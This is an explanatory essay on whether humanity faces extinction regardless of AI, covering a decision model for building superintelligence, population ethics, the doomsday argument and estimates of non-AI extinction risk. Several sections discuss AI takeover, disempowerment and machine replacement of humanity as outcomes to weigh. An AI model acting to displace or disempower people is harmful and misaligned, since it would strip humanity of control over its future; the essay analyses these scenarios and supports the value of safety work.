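# Whether humanity is doomed with or without AI, and whether replacement by machines is worse than other futures

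## What the claims are and how they bear on AI

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Several companies are trying to build one, and many researchers fear that it could kill everyone or take control of the future away from humans. Much of the argument over that danger assumes that humanity would otherwise continue, but some writers hold that humanity will die out or give way to something else whatever happens with AI. Some of them conclude that the danger from AI matters less than it seems. Others accept that machines might replace humanity and ask whether that would be worse than the alternatives: an empty Earth, slow decline, lasting tyranny, or a human future without superintelligence.

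Estimating how likely humanity is to survive without AI requires evidence about wars, pandemics, asteroids and birth rates, and some of that evidence is thin. The value of that survival, or of replacement by machines, is a question for ethics, especially population ethics, which deals with the value of lives that may or may not come into existence.

### Four meanings of "doomed anyway"

The phrase "we are doomed anyway" can mean that every living person will die (mortality), that humanity will end some day (eventual extinction), that it will end soon even if nobody builds superintelligence (early extinction), or that machines will replace humanity whatever anyone does (inevitable succession). People can easily switch between these claims without noticing.

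Joscha Bach, an AI researcher and cognitive scientist, comes close to making all four claims in *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, a 2023 interview on the podcast The Inside View. He likens humanity to a locust swarm. Technology has raised the population from a few hundred million to several billion, but he doubts that this way of living can last and thinks that growth this fast tends to end in a crash. He concludes, "Per default, our species is going to expire." Later he says much the same about the individual, who at best reaches eighty or so in growing pain and is therefore "completely dead by default". He also expects smarter species to live on Earth after humans go extinct, whatever the cause.

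The host objected that "dead by default" might refer to asteroids and nuclear wars adding up over millions of years, or to the next century or two, and that the second would be a much bigger claim. Bach answered that he had in mind a technological civilisation living in peace and plenty, and not necessarily the species. The host then asked how likely it was that half the people now alive would die within fifty years from causes other than AI. Bach would not put a number on it. (Ordinary ageing would come close to killing half of them by itself, which shows how readily mortality slips into talk of extinction.)

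The four claims lead to different conclusions about AI. The claim about mortality can be used to argue for building superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people a day, and a superintelligence might find ways to prevent most of those deaths. At most, this gives people now alive a reason to accept some risk from AI in exchange for a chance at much longer lives. Even that conclusion assumes that superintelligence could hold off ageing and that the interests of people now alive should settle the matter. Mortality by itself has no bearing on the fate of the species, since every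 earlier generation has died and humanity has gone on.

Eventual extinction is the most certain of the four claims and has the least to do with AI. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that humanity must go extinct at some point, if only because the universe will eventually be unable to support life. An ending as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision, and she reserves the word for extinction that comes early. The late ending will come with or without superintelligence, so it gives no reason to prefer either choice. But the choice could affect how many people live before then. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people would be born over another ten million years if the population stayed steady and people lived for a hundred years.

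If pandemics, wars or new weapons are likely to end humanity within a few generations, then refusing to build superintelligence is also a gamble. Bostrom argues that no risk-free baseline exists, and he expects the chance of extinction from causes other than AI to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. Someone who agrees may accept more danger from AI, provided that AI would remove the other dangers. But this argument needs a probability and a date for extinction without AI, and Bach gave neither when his host asked.

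Inevitable succession is the claim that nobody can prevent machines from taking over. If it is true, never building them is not an option, and the only open questions are which machines take over, how soon and on what terms. The claim assumes both that somebody is bound to build superintelligence and that it will displace people. A person can accept the first part without the second, and then work on making superintelligence safe matters as much as ever. Combining inevitable succession with early extinction does not make a stronger case for building, because anyone who thinks the machines are coming regardless does not need a reason to build them.

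### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Bach's retreat from "species" to "civilisation" changes his prediction. Extinction is the death of the last human being. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies this definition strictly. A catastrophe that killed billions would not count as extinction while anyone remained alive, even if the survivors were too few to reproduce. Because humans live scattered over the Earth and some depend on modern infrastructure far less than others, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors as well as what would destroy the institutions.

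They use "collapse" to mean a large and lasting decline in the organisation, technology, economy and institutions that sustain global civilisation. A collapse can last for centuries and still be reversible. Showing that it is irreversible requires evidence that survivors could never regain enough capacity for a viable civilisation. Recovery does not have to restore today's states or industries.

Disempowerment leaves people alive and perhaps rich, but without meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. It could happen without a disaster if people and institutions hand one decision after another to automated systems, because the systems decide better or faster, until nobody has a practical way to take those decisions back. Such delegation is ordinary, and it becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

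These three outcomes can overlap, but none implies another. All of them can fall under existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of what humanity's future could have been. A Cambridge review, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), also counts irrecoverable collapse short of extinction as existential, along with some more exotic dystopias. Collapse that people recover from is not existential, however terrible.

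Machines complicate the definition of extinction. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, distinguished terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors, in Salon (2023). If machines killed everyone and then built a civilisation of their own, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. Whether "humanity" would have ended depends on what the word means. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns shows in *‘Humanity’* that writers use it in several senses, often according to what they value about human beings, so people who agree that humanity must survive can want quite different things. Bostrom writes of the survival of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include a machine civilisation.

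Replacement is the better word for a future in which machines hold the place humans now hold. It covers both human extinction and human survival without power.

### Building against never building

Suppose that someone must choose, once and for all, between building superintelligence and never building it. Let x be the chance that building ends in replacement, and b the chance that humanity goes extinct from other causes if nobody builds. Four outcomes need a value. G is the value of a future in which superintelligence turns out well, R that of replacement, H that of a continued human future without superintelligence, and E that of extinction with no successor. Multiply each value by its probability, add up each side, and building is the better choice when

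(1 − x)G + xR > (1 − b)H + bE.

If R is lower than G, the risk is worth taking only when x is less than (G − (1 − b)H − bE) / (G − R).

Let G be 100 and E be 0, which only fixes the scale. Nobody has measured H, but let it be 60, for a human future that is good but falls well short of the best. If replacement is as worthless as an empty Earth, so that R is also 0, and the background risk is 10%, then never building is worth 54 points, and building is the better choice while x is under 46%. If the background risk is 90%, never building is worth only 6 points, and building is better while x is under 94%. R could also be positive, since a machine civilisation might contain a good deal that is worth having, or negative, for instance if it held large numbers of beings in misery.

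| Value of replacement (R) | Highest tolerable x when b = 10% | Highest tolerable x when b = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | any risk, even certainty |
| 0 | 46% | 94% |
| −50 | 31% | about 63% |

Two people could both put x, the risk from AI, at 50% and still disagree about whether to build it. If both set R at 0, they would disagree only about the background risk, b, and if both set b at 10%, they would disagree about R, the value of the machines that might replace humanity. Most of the disagreement over whether humanity is doomed anyway is about b and R.

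People often compare the two dangers directly and favour building AI if it is less likely to destroy humanity than everything else is. The inequality reduces to this rule (x < b) only if a human future without superintelligence would be as good as one with it, and replacement by machines would be as bad as an empty Earth.

The inequality also favors building by including b only on the right, which amounts to assuming that a good superintelligence eliminates the background risk. If superintelligence instead leaves that risk unchanged, and R and E are 0, the chance of escaping the other dangers multiplies both sides and cancels out. The tolerable x is then 40% whether b is 10% or 90%. A high background risk therefore strengthens the case for superintelligence only to the extent that superintelligence would reduce that risk.

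A high background risk also doesn't make AI safety work less valuable once somebody has decided to build. Each percentage point cut from x adds one hundredth of the gap between G and R, whatever the value of b. With R at 0, cutting x by ten points gains 10 points of value, whether the world was otherwise safe or doomed. So it doesn't follow from "doomed anyway" that AI risk matters less. The gain does shrink if replacement by machines is valued more highly. With R at 50, the same cut gains 5 points.

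The formula has no separate term for collapse short of extinction. Such a collapse is included in H and lowers the average, and Bach's prediction belongs there once he has conceded that the species might survive. The formula also leaves out the option of building AI later, when it may be safer. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a constant background risk eventually makes building worthwhile, but it can still be better to wait at first.

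### Whose loss extinction would be

The four values depend on who counts. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because of its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, the fact that someone would have a good life also counts in favour of bringing them into existence. Suppose everyone now alive freely decided to have no children, and the last generation died content. It is hard to name anyone who would have lost by this on a person-affecting view, but the loss could be immense on an impersonal view, because the happy lives that might have followed would never take place.

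Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view for his paper and leaves the impersonal one for later work, a choice that changes the inputs considerably. For people alive today, H is a few more decades each, which he puts at forty years on average. Extinction three centuries from now would not affect them, so the b that matters to them is the chance of extinction within their lifetimes. If machines killed everyone, the victims would be no better off for having brilliant successors, so R would be as bad as E. An argument that machine successors could make up for the loss of humanity therefore needs an impersonal view, or something close to it. On that view, E is very bad, b matters a lot even when the danger is centuries off, and machine lives may count if the machines' welfare matters for its own sake.

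Torres classifies views on extinction by a different distinction, between going extinct, which is a process, and being extinct, which is the state that follows. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that the process involves suffering or cuts lives short. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian with a person-affecting view, held that people have no duty to keep the species going if all of them would rather not have children. Further-loss views hold that the state afterwards is also bad. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity is far smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone, because only the last would foreclose the whole human future. Some philosophers in this camp point to losses other than future happy lives, such as never completing a scientific theory of the universe. Pro-extinctionist views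 hold that being extinct would be better than carrying on. Their best-known proponent is David Benatar, who believes that coming into existence always harms the one who comes to exist. He would accept extinction only if people brought it about by ceasing to have children, not by killing.

These positions differ over how far E lies below H in the inequality. For Parfit the gap is enormous, so b matters a great deal. An equivalence theorist who expects humanity to die out peacefully and voluntarily might see no gap. If E is 60, the same as H, and G is 100 and R is 0, the tolerable x is 40% whatever the value of b. A violent end would lower E, and b would matter again. A pro-extinctionist might set E at 80 and keep the other values the same, though a consistent one might change those too. The usual inference would then be reversed, and the tolerable risk from AI would fall from 38% to 22% as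 the background risk rose from 10% to 90%.

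## The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument is based on the number of people born so far, whereas most estimates of the background risk are based on particular dangers such as wars, pandemics and asteroids. By a common estimate, that number is about 117 billion. If humanity lasts for millions of years and spreads through the galaxy, many trillions more will follow, and everyone alive today will have been among the very first humans. If it ends within a few centuries, people alive today will have had a fairly ordinary place in its history. According to the argument, we are more likely to have an ordinary place than a very early one, so an early end is more likely than the dangers alone would suggest.

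The cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first, but his lectures on it remained largely unpublished. The philosopher John Leslie developed it in papers from 1989 and in his book *The End of the World* (1996). In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) writes that roughly 10% of all humans so far are alive now, but that if humankind went on to colonise the galaxy, people alive now could easily be among the earliest 0.001% of all humans. He did not claim to have shown that the end is near. Someone who starts out very confident of survival can accept the argument and still be fairly confident, and Leslie hoped that people who took it seriously would work harder to reduce the dangers.

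### From a birth rank to a probability

Suppose an urn holds either ten numbered balls or a million, with even odds, and somebody draws ball number 7. The chance of drawing it was one in ten from the small set and one in a million from the large one, so the small set is now 100,000 times as likely. Leslie applies the same reasoning to birth order. The number on the ball corresponds to a person's birth rank (their place in the order of all human births), and the number of balls corresponds to the total number of humans who will ever live.

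Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, traces the argument to what he calls the self-sampling assumption, which says that observers should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in some reference class. In the simplest version, that class contains every past, present and future human. The assumption only sets how likely a given birth rank is under each hypothesis about how many humans will ever live, so it doesn't require believing that anyone was actually picked at random.

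Take two hypotheses, that 200 billion humans will ever live and that 200 trillion will. The chance of having any particular rank, such as 117 billion, is one in 200 billion on the first and one in 200 trillion on the second, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. If the smaller total had a prior probability (its probability before anyone considers birth rank) of only 1%, Bayes' theorem gives

(0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) = 10 / 10.99 ≈ 91%.

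If the doomsday argument multiplies the odds of early extinction by 1,000, a prior probability of 5% rises to 98%, but a prior of one in a million rises only to 0.1%, so Leslie's optimist can still consider early extinction unlikely.

Any birth rank below 200 billion yields the same factor of a thousand, so it makes no difference here that Bostrom uses 60 billion and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) uses about 50 billion. The figure varies with which prehistoric populations count as human. The rank does affect how soon humanity would reach the smaller total. After 117 billion births, that total leaves room for 83 billion more, or about 640 years at 130 million births a year. Falling birth rates would lengthen that period.

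Wolfgang Schwarz points out that there are many more than two possible totals. To argue that the effect is small, Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver spread the prior evenly over every whole number of billions up to 2,048. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of his book, Bostrom replies that a birth rank of 60 billion still lowers the expected population by over 43% in their example. The size of the shift depends on the prior, but probability always moves from larger totals to smaller ones.

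A Cro-Magnon philosopher could have used the same reasoning and would have been badly wrong. Bostrom accepts this but doesn't think it weakens the argument, because any probabilistic method misleads a few people in unusual positions. If every human guesses that they are not among the first tenth of all humans who will ever live, nine in ten will be right.

### Gott's interval

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott independently arrived at a similar argument that doesn't use a prior. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit. On that assumption, there was a 50% chance that the Wall was in the middle half of its life, and would therefore stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years (between a third of its current age and three times its current age). It came down twenty years later, as Gott (1997) recounts in *A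 grim reckoning*.

Gott (1993) applied the method to humanity in the journal *Nature*, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, and widened the interval to 95%. Let f be the fraction of a thing's total lifetime that has passed when someone observes it. If the moment is random, f is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a 95% chance that it lies between 0.025 and 0.975. The ratio of future to past is (1 − f)/f, which is 39 when f is 0.025 and 1/39 when f is 0.975. A species 300,000 years old should therefore last for another 7,700 to 11.7 million years. (Gott took an age of 200,000 years and got 5,100 to 7.8 million.)

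By the same formula, such a species has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of ending within the next century. But Bostrom argues that the method has to count births rather than years, because the population has grown so much that most people so far have lived late in human history. At 130 million births a year, 13 billion people will be born in the next century. The chance that fewer than 13 billion births remain is 13/(117 + 13), or 10%, about 300 times the figure based on years.

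Bostrom's main objection is also that Gott's rule leaves out the prior. A member of a gang that plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not expect it to last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. Gott could restrict the rule to cases where people have no other relevant information, but people know a good deal about threats to humanity. Bostrom adds that Gott's rule ignores some evidence that a thing will last, because a long-lasting thing is more likely to still exist when an observer turns up.

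Gott's formula does follow from Bayes' theorem if the prior probability of a total duration T is proportional to 1/T. The chance of observing something at any given age is also proportional to 1/T, and combining the two gives Gott's interval exactly. This prior favours no timescale, which fits the conclusion of Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, that the rule should be used only for phenomena with no identifiable time scales. Humanity has several, including the usual lifespan of mammal species and the interval between large asteroid impacts.

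Gott has defended the rule by citing its record. On the day his *Nature* paper appeared, he applied it to the 44 plays and musicals then running in New York, and all 36 that had closed by 1997 did so within the predicted range. He later tested it on the 313 world leaders in power that same day and reports a success rate of 94.55%, with one case still undecided. But one would expect a rate near 95% for any large collection of things observed at random ages. The interval can still be a poor estimate for a given leader, since anyone who knew that leader's age and term limit could do better.

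### The self-indication assumption

Leslie's version includes a prior, so these objections do not touch it. A widely discussed reply to him accepts his arithmetic and adds a piece of evidence, which is that the person doing the reasoning exists at all. The more people there will ever be, the more chances any particular person has of being one of them. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), people should therefore raise the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it contains. According to Bostrom, Kopf, Krtous and Page (1994) were the first to show that this cancels the doomsday argument exactly. With the same numbers as before:

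| Evidence considered | Weight of 200 billion | Weight of 200 trillion | Probability of the smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Birth rank, without SIA | 1,000 | 99 | 91% |
| Existence, with SIA | 1 | 99,000 | 0.001% |
| Existence and birth rank, with SIA | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |

The estimate ends where it began, and this happens for any prior and any two totals larger than the birth rank.

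The doomsday argument depends on whether your existence is evidence that many people will exist. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, examines this question with two imaginary experiments. In both, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. In the first experiment, she drew her subjects at random from a huge pool. Being chosen at all makes tails 100 times as likely as heads, and the low room number brings the odds back to even. In the second, she had promised you a place whatever happened. Being there is no evidence either way, so the low number makes heads 99% likely. Olum thinks that being born resembles the random draw, because every human ought to be able to reason about their birth in the same way. The experimenter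 could not have made the same promise to all thousand people, since only ten would have had rooms if the coin had landed heads.

Bostrom thinks SIA has unacceptable implications. He imagines physicists in the year 2100 with two equally good theories of the universe, one implying a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. Before they run a simple experiment to decide between them, a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, since by SIA the more populous theory is about a trillion times as likely to be true. SIA would also make people certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers if they initially gave the idea any nonzero probability. Bostrom finds it absurd to settle such questions by reasoning alone. In his view, people are samples only from observers who actually exist, because nobody could have found out that they did not exist.

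*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) defends the "presumptuous philosopher", who uses the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) to favour one physical theory over another before an experiment has tested them. People often infer past events from present evidence, and their own existence could be evidence of that sort. Nobody should be certain of SIA, so the experiment would still be worth running. Rejecting SIA also has presumptuous consequences. If archaeologists found that quadrillions of humans had lived in prehistory, someone who rejected SIA would have to doubt the finding, because it would make everyone alive today improbably late.

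The same paper raises a harder objection to doing without SIA, using a story from Bostrom. Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, billions of descendants will follow. Adam resolves that they will have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. They will be the only humans ever to live if a deer comes, and the first two of billions if it doesn't. By doomsday reasoning, Adam can confidently expect a deer. Bostrom accepts that Adam would be justified in expecting one, but denies that Adam's plan would cause it to come.

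In a less fanciful case, a bomb will destroy the world if a machine randomly picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50. Suppose that humanity will reach 200 trillion births if the bomb doesn't go off and stop at 200 billion if it does. Doomsday reasoning raises the known 2% chance of an explosion to 95%. That is very hard to accept, and it also counts against the original argument, which updates from prior to posterior in the same way.

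Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, aims to defuse the argument with a version of the principle that people should usually match their confidence to the chances they know. Leslie himself thought the argument was weaker if the world is indeterministic, and in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008) he allows that it may then fail to support a strongly pessimistic conclusion. Bostrom disagrees with him about that.

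SIA can also support pessimism. The researcher Katja Grace has applied it to the absence of visible aliens. She argues that some obstacle must stop most planets from producing civilisations that spread through space. If the obstacle comes late, many civilisations reach humanity's present stage and then fail, so the universe contains more observers in humanity's position than it would if life rarely started. SIA therefore makes a late obstacle more probable, and humanity would still have to face it. One reply is that SIA also makes an infinite universe more probable, and there the number of such observers would be infinite whether the obstacle came early or late.

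### Attempts to settle the argument

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, offers a version of the argument meant to survive SIA. He averages over the ways observers might be spread through space, and finds that favouring populous universes then has no effect on the number of observers to expect locally. He forecasts a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2% a year over the coming century, or roughly 18% in total. Bostrom had found that beliefs about aliens can change the answer even without SIA. If people knew that the universe held a million small civilisations and a million large ones, most observers would live in the large ones, and taking this into account would cancel the doomsday shift. If they did not know the proportions, an early birth rank would be evidence that small civilisations are common.

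Dieks (2007), whose earlier work introduced the idea behind SIA, argued that the cancellation does not depend on SIA. People who estimate the risk of nuclear war already know what year it is, and their estimate reflects that knowledge, so treating their place in history as new evidence would count it twice. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* also does not treat a person's birth rank as a separate piece of information. It concludes, more mildly than Leslie, that a birth rank is slightly informative about the total number of people who will ever live, because the two share a common scale.

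Both sides may be too precise. *Against Self-Location* (2024) questions whether rationality requires any particular probability for being one observer rather than another. If not, we need not accept either the 91% or the return to 1%. Carter's more modest principle, that observers must find themselves in conditions that allow observers to exist, would still hold.

Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, examines a version of the argument that uses importance instead of birth rank. The present looks like a turning point in human history, yet we should think it very unlikely in advance that anyone now alive is among the most important people who will ever exist. This would be less of a coincidence if humanity's future were short. Mogensen argues that this version avoids the crucial flaw in Leslie's, although he sees a way to resist its conclusion too.

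### The choice of reference class

Someone who accepts self-sampling still has to decide which observers to include. Olum changes his coin toss so that tails adds 990 chimpanzees to the ten humans, instead of 990 more people. The probability of heads would then depend on whether chimpanzees have the mental abilities to count as observers one might have been. If they do, a human in one of the first ten rooms should be 99% sure of heads, and otherwise the odds stay even.

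Leslie thought that people could define the reference class to suit their question, and that suitable priors would prevent silly results. Bostrom's counterexample is the class of people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose that this group will die out at the same moment as humanity, and that the evidence gives a 25% chance of this happening before 2100. A person's position among all humans differs from their position among people who know about Crick and Watson, so the two classes yield different answers from the same 25%. Adjusting the prior cannot reconcile these answers, because both classes concern the same event and the same evidence. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* raises a similar possibility in biology, where the same person can run one analysis for *Homo sapiens* and an overlapping one for the genus *Homo*.

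Bostrom concludes that the choice of reference class is partly subjective and that one person may legitimately use different classes at different times. He thinks the doomsday argument ultimately fails, though for different reasons than most of its critics give.

### What "doom" covers

If the argument works, it predicts that there will not be vastly more observers of the relevant class than there have been already. That could be because everyone dies, but the prediction would also hold if humanity survived with a much smaller population. At a million births a year, the 83 billion people still to be born under the smaller total would take 83,000 years to arrive.

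The argument's conclusion would also hold if humans turned into something else. Bostrom notes that if "posthumans" belong to a different class, the argument shows only that the change is likely to come before vastly more humans have lived. Leslie saw nothing wrong with either counting much-altered descendants as human, even ones with godlike intelligence, or leaving them out. He thought the question was not very urgent, because he saw little chance that within the next few centuries people would transfer human thought to machines in a way that led anyone to call the machines human. Bostrom answered in 2002 that many people who had studied the matter expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. Gott counted machines along with humans, and wrote that anyone who expects machines to secure a billion-year future should ask, "Why am I not an intelligent machine?"

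The choice can reverse the forecast. Suppose that the prior is 1% for extinction after 200 billion births with no successors, 9% for replacement by machines at the same point, with 200 trillion observers in all, and 90% for a human future of 200 trillion people. Self-sampling without SIA then gives:

| Outcome | Prior | If machines are in the class | If machines are outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
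| Extinction with no successors | 1% | 91% | 10% |
| Replacement by machines | 9% | 1% | 89% |
| Long human future | 90% | 8% | 1% |

A birth rank does not help decide between the last two columns, or between possible causes of extinction. If a pandemic and a hostile superintelligence would each end the human line at 200 billion births and leave no successors, each hypothesis becomes more probable by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. The argument could therefore support the claim that humanity will end early without showing that it would end early if nobody built superintelligence.

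## Extinction risks other than AI

Birth ranks cannot separate one cause of extinction from another, so estimating b, the background risk if nobody builds superintelligence, requires looking at the individual dangers. Humanity has a long record of surviving asteroids, eruptions and other natural dangers, but almost no record with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases and none with technologies not yet invented. Estimates of those newer risks therefore rest mostly on judgement.

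### Natural risks

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if natural dangers often wiped out species like ours. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record to set an upper limit on the combined risk from all natural causes, including any that nobody has thought of. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably even lower. If the record starts two million years ago, with the genus *Homo*, the same one-in-ten standard gives a yearly limit of 1 in 870,000. Over a century, these three limits come to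 about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

Survivorship bias could undermine this reasoning. Only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can study its own past, so its record might look long however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested this by modelling how long a new species takes to produce scientific observers. In their simplest model, observers are equally likely to emerge in any year. Even if this would typically take billions of years, the limits on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the few species that produced observers would have done so early. If humans typically died out within 1,000 years, a typical scientist would find only about 1,000 years of human history.

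The bias becomes severe only if science takes an almost fixed time to develop, such as 195,000 years. Every observer would then find a long record, so the record would carry no information about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because human groups developed at very different speeds. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

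Extinction rates in other species offer a check on estimates of human extinction risk that does not depend on humans having survived. The highest cited estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are more frequent, occurring about every 17,000 years by one estimate, but humans survived the most severe eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

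The limits on natural risk apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. President Kennedy thought the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had between a one-in-three and an even chance of ending in nuclear war. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest of those limits. Modern travel could also make a natural disease more dangerous. But anyone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year has to explain how modern conditions made the risk at least fourteen times higher.

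### Human-made risks

Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-wrote that study, estimated in his book *The Precipice* (2020) that the total chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century is one in six.

| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
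| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |

If the causes are independent, the rows other than AI combine to about 9%, or 0.09% a year. More than half of this comes from the two rows for unforeseen and other human-made risks. Ord also counted permanent losses of humanity's potential that leave people alive, so his figure for extinction alone would be lower.

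In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none of his figures had moved far. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen because emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, a collapse in funding for arms-control work, and the expiry in February 2026 of the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia. But his original estimate for nuclear war had been low because he knew of no scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to human extinction. He found the news on pandemics mixed. Governments had handled Covid badly and then spent little on preparing for worse pandemics, but scientists had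 developed several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years.

The Forecasting Research Institute sought a wider range of opinion in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were alive. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The participants also estimated the chance of a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The experts put this at 20%, and the chance of one caused by AI at 12%. The superforecasters put it at 9%, and thought nuclear war (4%) a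 more likely cause than AI (2%).

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec, 2025) cites a newer estimate from the forecasting site Metaculus. In February 2025, forecasters there gave an average probability of 9% to extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 8 percentage points.

| Estimate | AI | Other causes | Other causes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Precipice*: existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 9% | 0.09% |
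| Tournament experts: extinction by 2100 | 3% | 3% | 0.04% |
| Tournament superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Metaculus: extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 8% | 1% | 0.01% |

The figures for other causes are rough, especially those from the tournament, because subtracting one median from another does not give the median of the difference. They also mostly concern sudden catastrophes and leave out a slow decline through falling birth rates.

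Nobody can check such estimates against past human extinctions, and skill at predicting next year's events may not carry over to the year 2100. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, report that the two groups' estimates barely converged after months of debate, even though participants were rewarded for persuading one another. Ord asked readers to take only the order of magnitude from his numbers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes this warning and adds that people could still anchor too strongly on his estimates.

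None of these forecasters considered extinction from other causes likely this century, but their estimates can't establish whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 0.01%. The estimates are also for the world the forecasters expect, which includes AI, so they don't give the risk from other causes in a world that never builds superintelligence. In such a world, AI might do less to speed up dangerous biology, but there would be no superintelligence to help with defence.

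### Why constant risk makes extinction certain

Fatalists are right that any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually makes extinction certain. At 0.1% a year, humanity has an even chance of surviving for about 690 years and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. At 1 in 870,000 a year, the limit for natural risks, it has an even chance of surviving for about 600,000 years.

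Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the yearly risk of extinction falls fast enough for the sum of all future yearly risks to be finite. If that sum is X, the chance of never going extinct is e^(−X). For example, if the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, X is about 0.14 and humanity has an 87% chance of never going extinct.

Suppose instead that the risk starts at the same level but falls more and more slowly, reaching a tenth of that level after 900 years and a hundredth after 9,900. (The yearly risk is 0.1/(100 + t), where t is the number of years elapsed.) The sum of the yearly risks now grows without limit, so extinction is eventually certain, but humanity would still have a 40% chance of lasting a million years.

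### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a reason to think the risk might rise. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have no good way to uninvent a technology once they have it.

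His best-known example imagines that nuclear weapons, which in reality require rare materials and large facilities, had turned out to be easy to make at home from common materials. If only one person in 100 million were willing to use one, that would still be 80 people in a population of eight billion, enough to cause a catastrophe. A black ball could also be a technology that gives states a strong incentive to strike first, or that gives millions of people a reason to do individually harmless things that together are ruinous.

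Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing acts that almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation here means, for example, the death of at least 15% of the world's population, so a vulnerable world need not end in extinction.

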